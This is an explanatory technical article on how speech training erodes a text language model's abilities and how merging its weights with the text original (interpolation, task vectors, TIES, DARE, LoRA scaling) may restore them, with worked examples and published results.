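# Merging speech-tuned language models with their text originals to recover lost abilities

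## How a text model is taught speech, and what it loses

A speech language model is a large language model that takes in speech, produces speech, or both. Developers rarely train one from scratch. They start from a finished text model, called the text backbone, which already has facts, grammar and some ability to reason, and train it further on recordings. The speech-tuned model can transcribe or answer a spoken question, but it often does worse than its backbone at written tasks. One remedy is model merging, which combines the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) of the speech-tuned model with those of the text original, either by averaging them or by adding a weight difference that carries the lost behaviour. Merging does not strictly require further training.

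A simpler design, called a cascade, avoids the problem by leaving the text model unchanged. A speech recogniser transcribes the user's speech, the text model answers, and a synthesiser reads the answer aloud. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (Arora, Chang and colleagues, 2025) calls this a strong baseline, but the transcript discards tone, emotion and the speaker's identity, so the text model can take a sarcastic remark literally. The chain also accumulates errors and adds delay. These drawbacks are why researchers train one model to handle sound directly.

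### Two ways to connect speech to a text model

Text models process writing as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. An embedding matrix turns each number into a vector, the network's layers transform the vectors, and an output head scores how likely each token in the vocabulary is to come next. Speech can enter this process at two points.

One design puts a speech encoder in front of the text model. The encoder is a separate network, already trained on audio, that turns a waveform into a sequence of vectors; it often comes from OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper. A smaller network, the adapter, then converts these vectors to the text model's input width and usually shortens the sequence. According to the survey *When Large Language Models Meet Speech* (2025), most adapters shorten it by convolution, by dropping stretches in which a recogniser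 detects nothing new, or with a Q-Former, which condenses the sound into a fixed number of vectors. The text model receives the adapter's vectors alongside the embeddings of any written prompt. It still outputs text, so it cannot speak unless the developers add something more. *Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate* (2025) notes that developers often freeze both the encoder and the text model and train only the adapter.

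The other design turns speech into tokens. Engineers run recordings through an encoder, sort the resulting vectors into clusters, and replace each vector with the number of its cluster. The usual recipe, according to *Beyond Encoder Fusion* (2026), then removes immediate repetitions and sometimes compresses frequent sequences. The cluster numbers join the vocabulary as extra tokens, which the model predicts as it predicts words. A network called a vocoder turns the predicted speech tokens back into sound. Hsiao, Lu and colleagues at National Taiwan University built such a model by adding 10,000 speech tokens to a Llama 3.2 text model with 11 billion parameters (*Analyzing Mitigation Strategies for Catastrophic Forgetting in End-to-End Training*, 2025).

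For merging, the important difference between the designs is which weights they add. One design adds an encoder and an adapter, which are new components. Vocabulary expansion adds a row to the embedding matrix and to the output head for each speech token, as the survey *Recent Advances in Speech Language Models* (2024) describes for the embeddings. In both designs, the attention and feed-forward layers keep their shape, as do the embedding and output rows for text tokens. A merge can average these shared parameters position by position, because each has a counterpart in the text original. The added weights have no counterpart, so a merge has to leave them as they were after speech training.

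Some models combine the two designs. The *Fun-Audio-Chat Technical Report* (Tongyi Fun Team, Alibaba, 2025) describes one that takes in speech through Whisper and an adapter and generates speech tokens with an extra output network. The text backbone between these input and output components comes from the Qwen3 family and is the only part that can be merged with the text original.

If the developers froze the backbone throughout, its weights still equal the original's and a merge would change nothing. If they trained it, the added parts adapted to the backbone as it changed, so moving its weights back towards the text original's risks a mismatch between the backbone and those parts.

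### Base models, instruct models and LoRA

Most text models come in two versions. The base model is pre-trained on a huge body of text only to predict the next token, so it continues a passage rather than answering a request. The instruct model is the base model trained further on instructions and good responses, and often then on human preferences between responses. Models learn to refuse harmful requests largely through this further training.

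Speech training can start from either the base or the instruct version of a text model. Hsiao and colleagues started from an instruct model. In *Unlocking Speech-Text Compositional Powers*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately started from the base version of Qwen3-8B and added the instruction tuning afterwards as a weight difference.

Developers also choose how to change the backbone. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, beside it. For an input x, the layer then computes

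y = Wx + (s/r) · BAx

where r, the rank, is the narrow dimension of A and B, and s is the LoRA scale, which sets how strongly the addition acts. A square matrix with 4,096 rows holds about 16.8 million weights; a LoRA addition of rank 64 for the same matrix holds about 0.5 million. The product BA has the same shape as W, so an engineer can add it into W once training ends and treat the result as an ordinary matrix. A model trained with LoRA is therefore just as open to merging as a fully fine-tuned one. Many recipes mix the methods. Hsiao and colleagues used LoRA with rank 64 and scale 16 on the self-attention matrices, and fully trained the embeddings, the output heads and the last five self-attention layers.

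### How researchers measure the loss

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on new data. Michael McCloskey and N. J. Cohen called it "catastrophic interference" in 1989. In current language models, it can affect robustness, reasoning and safety behaviour as well as accuracy on particular tasks, according to *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026).

Researchers use three kinds of test to find where a speech model has lost ability. T2T (text to text) gives the model a written question and scores its written answer, as in tests of the backbone. S2T (speech to text) uses a spoken question and a written answer, and S2S (speech to speech) uses speech for both. Hsiao and colleagues tested their model on the same questions in all three ways. For S2S, they transcribed the spoken reply with Whisper and accepted it if the transcript contained the right answer,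 so a slurred word could cause a correct reply to be marked wrong.

T2T isolates forgetting because it involves no audio. A poor S2T score can come from forgetting or from cross-modal misalignment, and *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (Cuervo, Seto and colleagues, 2025) separates the two formally. It defines forgetting as the statistical distance (Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the backbone's next-token predictions and the speech-tuned model's predictions on the same written text. The distance is zero when the two models agree completely. Cross-modal misalignment compares the speech-tuned model's predictions after a written passage with its predictions after the same passage with parts of it spoken.

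They then measured four published speech models against their text backbones on six multiple-choice benchmarks, with both written and spoken questions.

| Speech model | Points below backbone, written questions (T2T) | Points below backbone, spoken questions (S2T) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio-7B | 2.2 | 17.8 |
| DiVA (Llama 3.1 8B) | 3.0 | 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| GLM-4-Voice-9B | 13.6 | 20.1 |

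Only GLM-4-Voice showed substantial forgetting. Qwen2-Audio could still answer written questions almost as well as its backbone, and its problem was misalignment, a difficulty connecting sound to its existing knowledge. In models that Cuervo and colleagues trained themselves, misalignment alone explained about 75% of the variation in spoken performance, and forgetting explained only about another 5%. Averaging a model with its text original moves its written predictions back towards the original's, but it can't directly repair misalignment because the original contains no information about speech.

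Other training methods cause much larger losses. In *Adapting Text LLMs to Speech via Multimodal Depth Up-Scaling*, Yano, Suzuki and Watanabe (2026) trained the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 on 48,000 hours of English speech recognition data, with no text-only data mixed in. Its average score on eight text benchmarks fell from 69.0% to 36.5%. Guessing would score about 34%, since five of the benchmarks offer four choices and three offer two. LoRA did no better, at 33.4%, although the researchers had set its rank far above the usual so that it would train as many weights as their proposed method.

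### Why speech training disturbs text ability

Speech takes far more tokens than text. The Fun-Audio-Chat team gives typical rates of 25 speech tokens a second against about 3 text tokens. Du and colleagues give a larger ratio of about twenty to one, based on the sentence "How are you", which needs at most five text tokens but 60 to 200 speech tokens. Speech tokenisers differ, and some emit several tokens for each moment of sound. A training run of a given size therefore covers much less content in speech than in text. When the model has to generate speech, most of the predictions that training corrects are about sound rather than language.

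Hsiao and colleagues split speech training into three stages, with recognition first, then synthesis, then spoken question answering. Written ability fell most during synthesis, although that stage used the same recordings as recognition. The order never varied, so accumulated training could also explain the drop.

Speech data also differs from text data in content. Cuervo and colleagues sorted samples into 64 subject domains and found that a large web text corpus covered a wide range of them, while two of the largest public speech corpora were concentrated in a few. *SelfAug* (2025), a study of text models trained to answer from retrieved documents, links larger shifts in the data to more forgetting, especially of instruction following. However, when Cuervo and colleagues synthesised speech from part of a broad web corpus and trained on it with the standard objective, forgetting was slightly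 worse than with the narrow recordings, so subject matter can't be the only cause.

The learning rate, the size of each training step, also matters. Fun-Audio-Chat reports that high rates degrade the backbone and worsen forgetting, while low rates slow or stall training. A high rate quickly moves the shared weights far from their starting values, and nothing in a pure speech objective pulls them back.

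The amount of damage is hard to predict. As a control, Du and colleagues trained the instruct version of Qwen3-8B on 30,000 hours of speech and found milder forgetting than they had expected. The model scored 78.5% on spoken science questions, against 83.3% for a cascade built on the untouched model, but its score on a truthfulness test dropped from 71.1% to 42.1%. Du and colleagues suspect that their dataset was too small to do more harm. Yano and colleagues used only about 50% more audio, and their model ended up scoring no better than guessing, so the amount of audio is probably not the deciding factor. The backbones also differed in size, and Du and colleagues encoded only the melody and rhythm of each word, in five tokens, next to a written transcript.

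A low score is also weak evidence that an ability is gone from the weights. Research on "spurious forgetting" found that accuracy can drop sharply early in training while the ability stays recoverable. *Collapse, Repair, and Drift* (2026) takes its question from this research.

### Three losses a merge might repair

Knowledge is the broadest of these abilities. It comes mostly from pre-training, so both the base and the instruct version of the backbone hold it, and either could in principle restore it. Researchers usually test it with short factual questions in T2T mode, but the scores also depend on whether the model can reply at all. When Yano and colleagues asked their fully fine-tuned model to translate, simplify or summarise a spoken sentence, it repeated the word "in" over and over. A model in that state would fail any factual test, even if its weights still encoded the answers.

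Models learn to follow instructions through instruction tuning. The standard test of this ability is IFEval, a set of written prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. It measures the share of individual instructions that the model obeyed and the share of prompts in which it obeyed every instruction. In the National Taiwan University study, the second score fell from 67.1% to 9.2%. A speech model trained from a base model never had this ability, so a merge would have to add it rather than restore it.

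The evidence is thinnest on whether speech training weakens a model's refusal of harmful requests. Fun-Audio-Chat reports that its 8-billion-parameter model refused 98.65% of the requests in AdvBench, a collection of harmful prompts, when they were spoken. Competing speech models of similar size refused 88% to 100%. The paper gives no figures for the text backbones, so it is unclear whether speech training weakened refusals in any of these models. If it did, averaging with a base model would be the wrong remedy, because base models are not trained to refuse.

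### Why repair a finished model

Developers can prevent much of the loss if they plan for it. Experience replay mixes samples of earlier training data, in this case text instructions, into the speech training. Yano and colleagues point out that this increases the training computation in proportion to the added text, and that most developers of open-weight models don't publish their pre-training data. Their method freezes the whole backbone and trains new layers placed between the old ones, so removing the new layers restores the exact text model. Cuervo and colleagues trained their speech models to imitate the backbone's predictions, and on average, these models lost no accuracy on text.

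All of these decisions are made at the start of training, so someone who already has a finished speech model would have to train it again to benefit from them. Even the small run at National Taiwan University took about five days on four graphics processors. Outsiders could not reproduce Fun-Audio-Chat's training data, which ran to millions of hours of audio, some of it in-house. A merge needs the weights of the speech model and of the text model it came from, plus some arithmetic. Trying another mixing ratio takes little more than the time to test the result.

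## Averaging two sets of weights: the formula and why it can work

To average a speech-tuned model with its text original, an engineer computes, for every shared parameter,

merged = α × speech-tuned + (1 − α) × text original

where the merge weight α, between 0 and 1, is the speech-tuned model's share. If a weight is 0.30 in the text original and 0.50 after speech training, a merge at α = 0.8 sets it to 0.46. At α = 1 nothing changes, and at α = 0 every shared parameter returns to its original value. Researchers call this interpolation, because the merged weights lie on the straight line between the two models. Papers differ on which model the coefficient belongs to. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) attaches it to the original, so a coefficient of 0.2 in that paper corresponds to α = 0.8 in the formula above.

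### Task vectors

Rearranging the formula gives

merged = text original + α × (speech-tuned − text original)

The difference in brackets is the speech vector, the change that speech training made to each shared parameter. Averaging with the text original is the same as starting from the text original and adding a fraction α of the speech vector. The merge shortens the vector but keeps its direction, so it can't correct a poor direction. Alexandrov, Raychev and colleagues (2024) write in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Transfer via Model Merging* that smaller weight changes bring less forgetting but also less learning.

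Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, built a general method on such differences. They define a task vector τ as the weights after some training minus the weights before it. An engineer can then edit any model of the same architecture by computing

new weights = old weights + λτ

and choosing the scale λ on held-out data. Adding τ to the starting model with λ = 1 reproduces the trained model exactly. Values between 0 and 1 interpolate, and a negative λ subtracts the vector, which moves the model away from what the training taught.

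To test subtraction, Ilharco and colleagues trained the language model GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. A random vector of the same size changed neither figure, so the direction of the edit mattered. They tested addition on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Adding task vectors from two image classification tasks kept, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of two specialised models, and adding the vectors from all eight tasks kept 91.2%. Vectors from different tasks were nearly perpendicular, which Ilharco and colleagues suspect is why they interfered so little.

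Adding task vectors from two kinds of training is riskier than averaging, because the resulting weights don't lie between those of two working models, and no training run has reached them. Adding an instruction vector or a safety vector to a speech-tuned model carries this risk.

### A worked example with one weight

Suppose a model has a single weight w, with w = 0 in the text original and w = 1 in the speech-tuned model. Let the text loss be w² and the speech loss (1 − w)², where loss is the number that training is meant to reduce. Each model then has the lowest possible loss on its own task. Speech training has cut the speech loss from 1 to 0 and raised the text loss from 0 to 1.

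A merged model has w = α, so its text loss is α² and its speech loss is (1 − α)².

| Merge weight α | Text loss remaining | Speech gain given back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (speech-tuned) | 100% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 64% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 25% |
| 0.2 | 4% | 64% |
| 0 (text original) | 0% | 100% |

Moving halfway back to the text original leaves a quarter of the increase in text loss and gives up a quarter of the speech gain. If the losses changed in proportion to the distance, both figures would be a half. The trade-off is best near w = 1, where the speech loss is at the flat bottom of its bowl and hardly changes, while the text loss is on the steep side of its bowl and falls fastest. Each further step back loses more speech ability and recovers less text ability than the one before.

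The same percentages apply to a model with billions of weights if both losses are quadratic along the line between the models and each model sits at the minimum of its own loss. The percentages don't depend on how steeply each loss rises, but the best compromise between the two losses does. If the text loss were 4w², the sum of the two losses would be lowest at α = 0.2 instead of 0.5.

Real models meet these conditions only roughly. If speech training stopped while the speech loss was still falling, even a small move back toward the original weights reduces speech ability. Benchmarks also score answers as right or wrong, so a steady fall in loss can leave a score unchanged for a while and then raise it suddenly.

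### Interpolation in image classifiers

Weight averaging is decades old in optimisation. Its use to repair damage from fine-tuning owes much to *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* by Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021). They studied CLIP, which can classify images into categories it was never specifically trained on. Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, raised its accuracy on that set from 76.6% to 86.2%. But its average accuracy on five altered test sets, which include sketches and sculptures of the same objects, fell from 73.4% to 68.6%.

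Wortsman and colleagues' method, WiSE-FT (weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning), averages the original and the fine-tuned model. At α = 0.5, the merged model scored 86.8% on ImageNet and 76.9% on the altered sets, higher than either original or fine-tuned model on both measures. This can't happen in the one-weight example, where each of the two starting models is already the best possible on its own test. One conjecture, which they take from earlier work, is that training stops near the edge of a low-loss region and averaging moves the weights closer to its centre.

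Training less did not work as well as averaging in experiments by Wortsman and colleagues. They varied the learning rate and the number of training epochs, and also tried a penalty for moving away from the original weights, but none of these matched the results they got by varying α. The only other method that did was a running average of the weights kept during training.

They recommend α = 0.5 when nothing better is known, but that advice transfers poorly to speech. CLIP could already classify ImageNet photographs before fine-tuning, so the original and fine-tuned weights both had some skill at both tests. A text original has never processed speech. Their experiments also covered only image classification.

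*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* later extended the method to small language models fine-tuned on mathematical reasoning. The merged Gemma-2-2B was more likely to solve a competition problem within several attempts. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) also reached higher accuracy with less data when it started from a merged model. The original models could already process the problems, so these results still don't show what happens when one of the merged models cannot process one type of input, such as speech.

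### Why the line between two networks can be safe

A neural network's output depends on its weights in a highly non-linear way, so the average of two good networks is often useless. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, studied when averaging works. They trained two copies of a network on the same images in different random orders, then tested 30 evenly spaced mixtures of their weights. They define the error barrier as the highest error among the mixtures minus the mean error of the two trained networks. If the barrier is close to zero (they allow two percentage points), the networks have linear mode connectivity.

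When the copies shared only their random starting weights, the barrier was very large for all but the smallest network, with error midway between the copies rising to the level of random guessing. The barrier disappeared if the copies also shared the first part of their training; 3% of the training run was enough for a small image network, and about 20% for the larger ResNet-50.

Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, found the same pattern with fine-tuning. Models that started from the same pre-trained weights had no barrier between them, while models that started from the same random weights did. On one set of photographs, two fine-tuned models were 193 units apart in weight space, while two trained from random weights were 815 apart. It therefore matters that the models share starting weights that already contain trained abilities.

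Averaging the weights of two networks can fail partly because the order of the units inside a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. Suppose unit 1 detects nouns and unit 2 detects verbs in one network, and the roles are reversed in another. Averaging them position by position gives two units that each respond to a mixture of nouns and verbs. Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* that fine-tuning from common weights avoids this, because the pre-trained model has already fixed the role of each unit.

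Rofin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2022), in *Linear Interpolation In Parameter Space is Good Enough for Fine-Tuned Language Models*, showed that mixing weights can either work or fail in text models. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 Large on positive film reviews and another on negative ones. Every mixture of the two produced text of steady quality, and the tone shifted smoothly with α. They then mixed DistilGPT-2, a smaller model, with a model of the same architecture that they had trained from scratch, and every mixture failed at basic language tasks.

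A speech-tuned model and its text original share a trained starting point, because one is tuned from the other. This makes a low barrier between them likely, but linear mode connectivity doesn't guarantee a useful merge. Song and Zheng measure the barrier against the worse of the two endpoints. On a speech test that is by far the text original, so a line along which speech ability collapsed at α = 0.95 would still pass. Wortsman and colleagues use a stricter condition, that the merged model's accuracy at every α is at least the weighted average of the two parents' accuracies. CLIP met this condition on ImageNet and all five altered sets. A speech merge would need to meet it on both text and speech tests.

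### What happens when the change is large

Rofin and colleagues attribute the success of interpolation to the small difference between the two sets of weights. Almost any smooth function is close to a straight line over a short distance, so the network's outputs change roughly in proportion to α, and the merged model's outputs are close to the weighted average of its parents' outputs. The standard training loss for language models is bowl-shaped in those outputs. Under this approximation, the merged model's loss therefore can't exceed the weighted average of its parents' losses, which means there is no loss barrier between them.

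Song and Zheng give a bound that shows how the guarantee weakens with distance. The loss of the midpoint can exceed the mean of the parents' losses by at most

(c/8) × (distance between the models)²

where c is an upper limit on how sharply the loss curves. Doubling the distance quadruples the possible excess. Nobody knows a useful value of c for a large language model, so the bound can't predict how a particular merge will turn out.

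Ilharco and colleagues saw the same tendency in practice. When they raised the learning rate, models built by adding task vectors got worse faster than the individual fine-tuned models did. The speech-tuned models that forgot the most have probably also moved the farthest from their text originals, so merging may be least reliable where developers need it most. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned for only 1,000 steps at a very low learning rate, far less training than a typical speech run.

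Later studies have corrected the simple account in several ways:

- *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) replaced fine-tuned CLIP models with straight-line approximations and then added their task vectors. Accuracy dropped significantly, so the non-linear parts of the network contribute to the success of task arithmetic and the small-change explanation is incomplete.
- *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) found that language models fine-tuned from the same start can settle in a few separate low-loss regions. This matters most to anyone averaging several speech-tuned models with each other.
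- *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) fine-tuned CLIP in a new way and found that middling values of α were no longer close to the best. The paper suggests that the tuned weights may have left the region around the original. Of these findings, this one bears most directly on speech merges, because it concerns the line from an original to its own fine-tuned version.

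Theory offers limited help so far. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) proves that adding task vectors works in non-linear Transformers (the type of network used in current language models), but only for simple yes-or-no classification tasks. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, interprets a task vector as an approximate gradient, the direction a single training step would move the original model. Neither result covers training that teaches a text model to process sound, so engineers have to test each merge.

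### Lowering the LoRA scale

For a model trained with LoRA, an engineer can often interpolate by changing one number. Because a LoRA layer computes Wx + (s/r) · BAx, the speech vector for the frozen matrix W is (s/r) · BA, and a merge at merge weight α gives

W + (αs/r) · BA

This is the same layer with the LoRA scale lowered from s to αs. Halving the scale is therefore the same as merging at α = 0.5, and an engineer can do it when loading the model, without saving new weights.

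Scaling the adapter is identical to merging the weights only if the adapter (here, the LoRA matrices) holds every change that training made to the shared parameters. In the National Taiwan University model it doesn't, because Hsiao and colleagues also trained some weights in full. Halving that model's LoRA scale would halve the LoRA additions but leave the other changes at full strength. A merge at α = 0.5 would also have to average the fully trained weights with their originals. Another easy mistake is to halve both LoRA matrices, A and B, which leaves only a quarter of their product.

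### Parameters with no counterpart

Ilharco and colleagues avoided the problem of added weights, such as a speech model's encoder, by choosing models that need no new parameters for fine-tuning. They left merging only the shared weights for future work.

That option, copying every added weight unchanged from the speech-tuned model, is the simplest. Raunak, Grundkiewicz and Junczys-Dowmunt (2024) describe it in *On Instruction-Finetuning Neural Machine Translation Models* for a case much like vocabulary expansion, where they added instruction tokens to a translation model and fine-tuned it. In an optional last step, they apply one α to all parameters that the old and new models share, and pick the α with the best score. They report that this works well against losses in general translation quality, but they give no figures and didn't use it in their main experiments.

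Copying carries a risk in models that predict text and speech tokens with one output head, because the two kinds of token compete for the same probability. A merge changes the output rows for text tokens but not those for speech tokens, so it can shift probability toward text and make the model produce a word where it should produce sound.

The alternative is to create a counterpart. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) worked with image models that had no classification layer for the new task. It first trained only that layer, with the rest of the network frozen, then trained the whole network and averaged the weights from the two stages. For speech, this would mean freezing the text original, training the added speech parts, saving a copy, and only then training the whole model. Both sets of weights would then include every parameter, and the saved copy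 would already have some speech ability, as CLIP had for ImageNet. Someone repairing a finished model can do this only if the developers saved such a copy.

Averaging the added weights with their starting values makes little sense. New embedding rows usually start out random or near an average, so moving them back would erase what they learned. A pre-trained encoder such as Whisper has useful original weights, but averaging with them would restore only how it processed sound before speech tuning.

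### One merge weight or one for each block

A text model is a stack of similar blocks, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part. Instead of one α for the whole model, an engineer can give each block b its own:

merged block b = α_b × speech-tuned block b + (1 − α_b) × original block b

Setting some α_b to 0 and others to 1 replaces whole blocks with their originals. The case for separate values is that blocks differ in sensitivity. In the image networks that Neyshabur and colleagues studied, layers near the output tolerated less change than layers near the input. This doesn't settle which blocks should get a high α, because moving a sensitive block back may hurt speech performance, while leaving it altered may hurt text performance equally. Finer schemes include one, mentioned by Wortsman and colleagues, that weights every parameter by an estimate of its importance, and methods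 such as TIES and DARE, which edit task vectors before adding them.

Using different values of α for different blocks also loses the protection of the straight line between the two models, because the merged model is no longer on it. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by two weights in turn. The weights are 1 and 1 in the text original and 2 and 0.5 in the speech-tuned model, so both networks return their input unchanged. A single α of 0.5 gives weights of 1.5 and 0.75, which multiply the input by 1.125. Taking the first weight from the speech-tuned model and the second from the original gives 2 and 1, which double the input.

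The search is also harder. Testing ten values of a single α takes ten rounds of evaluation, but ten values for each of 32 blocks allow 10³² combinations, so an engineer needs a rule or a search method to choose among them. With so many values to adjust, it is easy to overfit the merge to the questions used for tuning, so the final check has to use text and speech tests that were not used in the search.

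## Merging once, after speech training has finished

Merging takes the least compute when it is done once, after speech training has finished, with no further training. Two studies from 2025 tried this and got nearly opposite results. Hsiao and colleagues merged a model that listens and speaks with its text original, and recovered almost none of its lost text ability. Marincione, Crisostomi and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Bioacoustic Foundation Models*, merged a model that identifies animals from recordings, and recovered much of its ability to follow instructions. Hsiao and colleagues moved the weights only a few per cent of the way back to the text original, while Marincione, Crisostomi and colleagues tried the whole range, which probably explains much of the disagreement.

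### A Llama model that learned to listen and speak

Hsiao and colleagues started from Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, a Meta model that handles text and images, and removed its image encoder. They then trained it in three stages, each continuing from the weights of the one before:

- **Speech recognition.** The model receives a short written instruction and a recording, in the form of speech tokens, and outputs the transcript. The data were the 960 hours of LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings.
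- **Speech synthesis.** The same recordings serve in the other direction. The model receives a sentence and outputs it word by word, giving the text tokens of a word, then its speech tokens, then the next word. Without this alternation, training often failed to converge.
- **Spoken question answering.** The model receives a spoken question. It writes out the question, writes the answer, and then repeats the answer with text and speech tokens alternating. The questions and answers came from Magpie-Air, a set of written instructions and replies that its makers generated with Llama 3 8B. The team filtered out topics that are awkward to say aloud, such as mathematics and code, and turned the rest into sound with a speech synthesiser.

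The team trained the model to predict only the responses, not the prompts. The model went through the data twice in each of the first two stages and once in the third. The team trained some weights with LoRA and others in full.

The team tested the models on three sets of short factual questions, LLaMA-Questions, Spoken WebQuestions and Audio Trivia QA, in all three modes (T2T, S2T and S2S), and on IFEval in writing. On written LLaMA-Questions, the text original answered 70.0% correctly, and the speech-tuned model answered 14.3% after the three stages. Accuracy fell from 61.5% to 3.6% on Spoken WebQuestions and from 78.9% to 6.0% on Audio Trivia QA. Written question answering recovered slightly during the last stage. The team suggests this may be because the written answers in that stage restored a little of the old knowledge.

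The speech-tuned model also did badly at the task it had just trained on. It answered 7.3% of LLaMA-Questions correctly when it heard the question and wrote the answer, and 8.0% when it spoke the answer. This left very little speech ability for a merge to preserve. Because a model can't speak facts it has lost, a good repair should have raised its spoken scores along with its written ones.

### The repairs they compared

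The team saved a copy of the weights after each stage. Call the text original θ₀ and the copies after recognition, synthesis and question answering θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃. Their linear merge was a weighted average of all four:

merged = 0.02 θ₀ + 0.03 θ₁ + 0.05 θ₂ + 0.90 θ₃

They also merged the copies with TIES and DARE, two methods from research on merging text models. As another repair, they lowered the LoRA scale from 16 to 15 or 14. They said they tried only these two values because their computing budget was limited.

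The team compared merging with experience replay, which needs a new training run. At every stage, they added a random sample from each earlier dataset, equal in size to 0.5% of the current stage's data. They counted written instructions as the earliest dataset, so the additions came to 0.5% of the data in the first stage, 1% in the second and 1.5% in the third. Since they didn't have Llama's own instruction-tuning data, they used Magpie-Air instead, assuming its distribution was similar. Magpie-Air was also the source of the spoken questions in the last stage, so the replayed text matched this model's training more closely than most developers could arrange.

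### TIES: trim, elect a sign, average what agrees

*TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) addresses how to combine several models, each fine-tuned from the same original on a different task. Plain averaging dilutes an important change to a weight when the other models barely changed that weight. When two models moved the same weight in opposite directions, their changes cancel and the merged model loses both.

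TIES works on the models' task vectors in three steps:

1. **Trim.** In each task vector, keep the largest changes and set the rest to zero. Yadav and colleagues' standard recipe keeps the top 20% by size.
2. **Elect a sign.** For each weight, add up the trimmed changes across all models. The sign of the total becomes the direction for that weight, so large changes count for more than small ones.
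3. **Merge the changes that agree.** For each weight, average only the changes whose sign matches the elected one. Zeros and changes in the other direction don't count.

The merge multiplies the result by a scale λ and adds it to the original weights. The table below shows an example with two models of four weights each, where the merge keeps the larger half of each model's changes.

| Weight | Model A's change | Model B's change | After trimming (A, B) | Plain average | TIES |
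|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.8 | +0.1 | +0.8, 0 | +0.45 | +0.8 |
| 2 | −0.1 | +0.5 | 0, +0.5 | +0.20 | +0.5 |
| 3 | +0.6 | −0.9 | +0.6, −0.9 | −0.15 | −0.9 |
| 4 | +0.2 | −0.2 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

TIES keeps every surviving change at close to full strength. On weight 3, the models truly disagree, and model B wins outright.

The evidence for the method comes from text and image models. Yadav and colleagues found that keeping only the largest 20% of changes barely affected average accuracy on eleven tasks. Reversing the direction of the largest changes sharply reduced accuracy, while reversing the smallest 70% to 80% made little difference. On seven language tasks with the T5-large model, TIES reached 76.9% accuracy, compared with 73.3% for adding task vectors.

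Repairing a speech model requires shrinking the changes that speech training made, but TIES is designed to prevent merging from shrinking changes. Including the text original in a TIES merge also has no effect, because its task vector is zero everywhere and step 3 ignores zeros.

### DARE: drop changes at random and enlarge the rest

*Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced DARE (drop and rescale), which also works on task vectors. DARE sets each change in the vector to zero with probability p, then divides the remaining changes by 1 − p.

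Suppose training moved a weight by 0.02 and p is 0.9. DARE returns the weight to its original value nine times out of ten and otherwise moves it by 0.2, so the average movement is still 0.02. Each output of a layer adds up thousands of such terms, so the errors largely cancel and the output stays close to its value before dropping. When DARE removed 90% of the changes from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, each layer's outputs kept a cosine similarity above 0.95 with those of the model before dropping (1 would mean the same direction). Dropping without rescaling gave about 0.68.

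A DARE-treated model is a sparse approximation of the fine-tuned model. Making each model sparse in this way before merging reduces conflicts between them. Yu and colleagues used DARE to merge an instruction-following model with a mathematics model, both fine-tuned from Llama 2. The merged model solved about 66% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 2.2% for the instruction model alone, with no loss in instruction following. Adding the task vectors without DARE worked equally well, so DARE contributed little in that case.

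DARE works when the changes are small, within about 0.002 per weight, but is known to fail when they are larger. Yu and colleagues tested a coding model fine-tuned from Code Llama, which is Llama 2 after a further 500 billion tokens of training on code. They computed the model's changes relative to Llama 2 instead of Code Llama, and these were often larger than 0.01. Dropping just 10% of them cut the model's score on one coding benchmark from 63.4% to zero. If speech training moves weights as far as a long continuation of pre-training does, DARE will damage a speech model even at a low drop rate. Hsiao and colleagues don't report how far their weights moved.

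### Results without replay

The table gives the scores for each repair on its own, in per cent. The first three columns are written questions with written answers.

| Repair | LLaMA-Questions, T2T | WebQuestions, T2T | Trivia QA, T2T | IFEval, whole prompts | LLaMA-Questions, S2S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text original | 70.0 | 61.5 | 78.9 | 67.1 | – |
| No repair | 14.3 | 3.6 | 6.0 | 9.2 | 8.0 |
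| Linear merge | 19.3 | 5.6 | 7.8 | 8.5 | 7.7 |
| TIES | 12.7 | 3.7 | 4.9 | 10.9 | 2.7 |
| DARE | 4.0 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 11.8 | 1.7 |
| LoRA scale 15 | 15.0 | 4.5 | 5.9 | 9.1 | 6.7 |
| LoRA scale 14 | 16.0 | 4.0 | 0.3 | 7.9 | 6.7 |
| Experience replay | 66.3 | 55.2 | 66.4 | 47.5 | 28.7 |

The linear merge recovered 5 of the 55.7 points lost on LLaMA-Questions, about a tenth, and under 4% of the loss on both WebQuestions and Trivia QA. Replay recovered 93% of the loss on LLaMA-Questions, 89% on WebQuestions and 83% on Trivia QA, but only about two thirds on IFEval. Replay also more than tripled the spoken score, as one would expect if the missing knowledge had been making the spoken answers worse.

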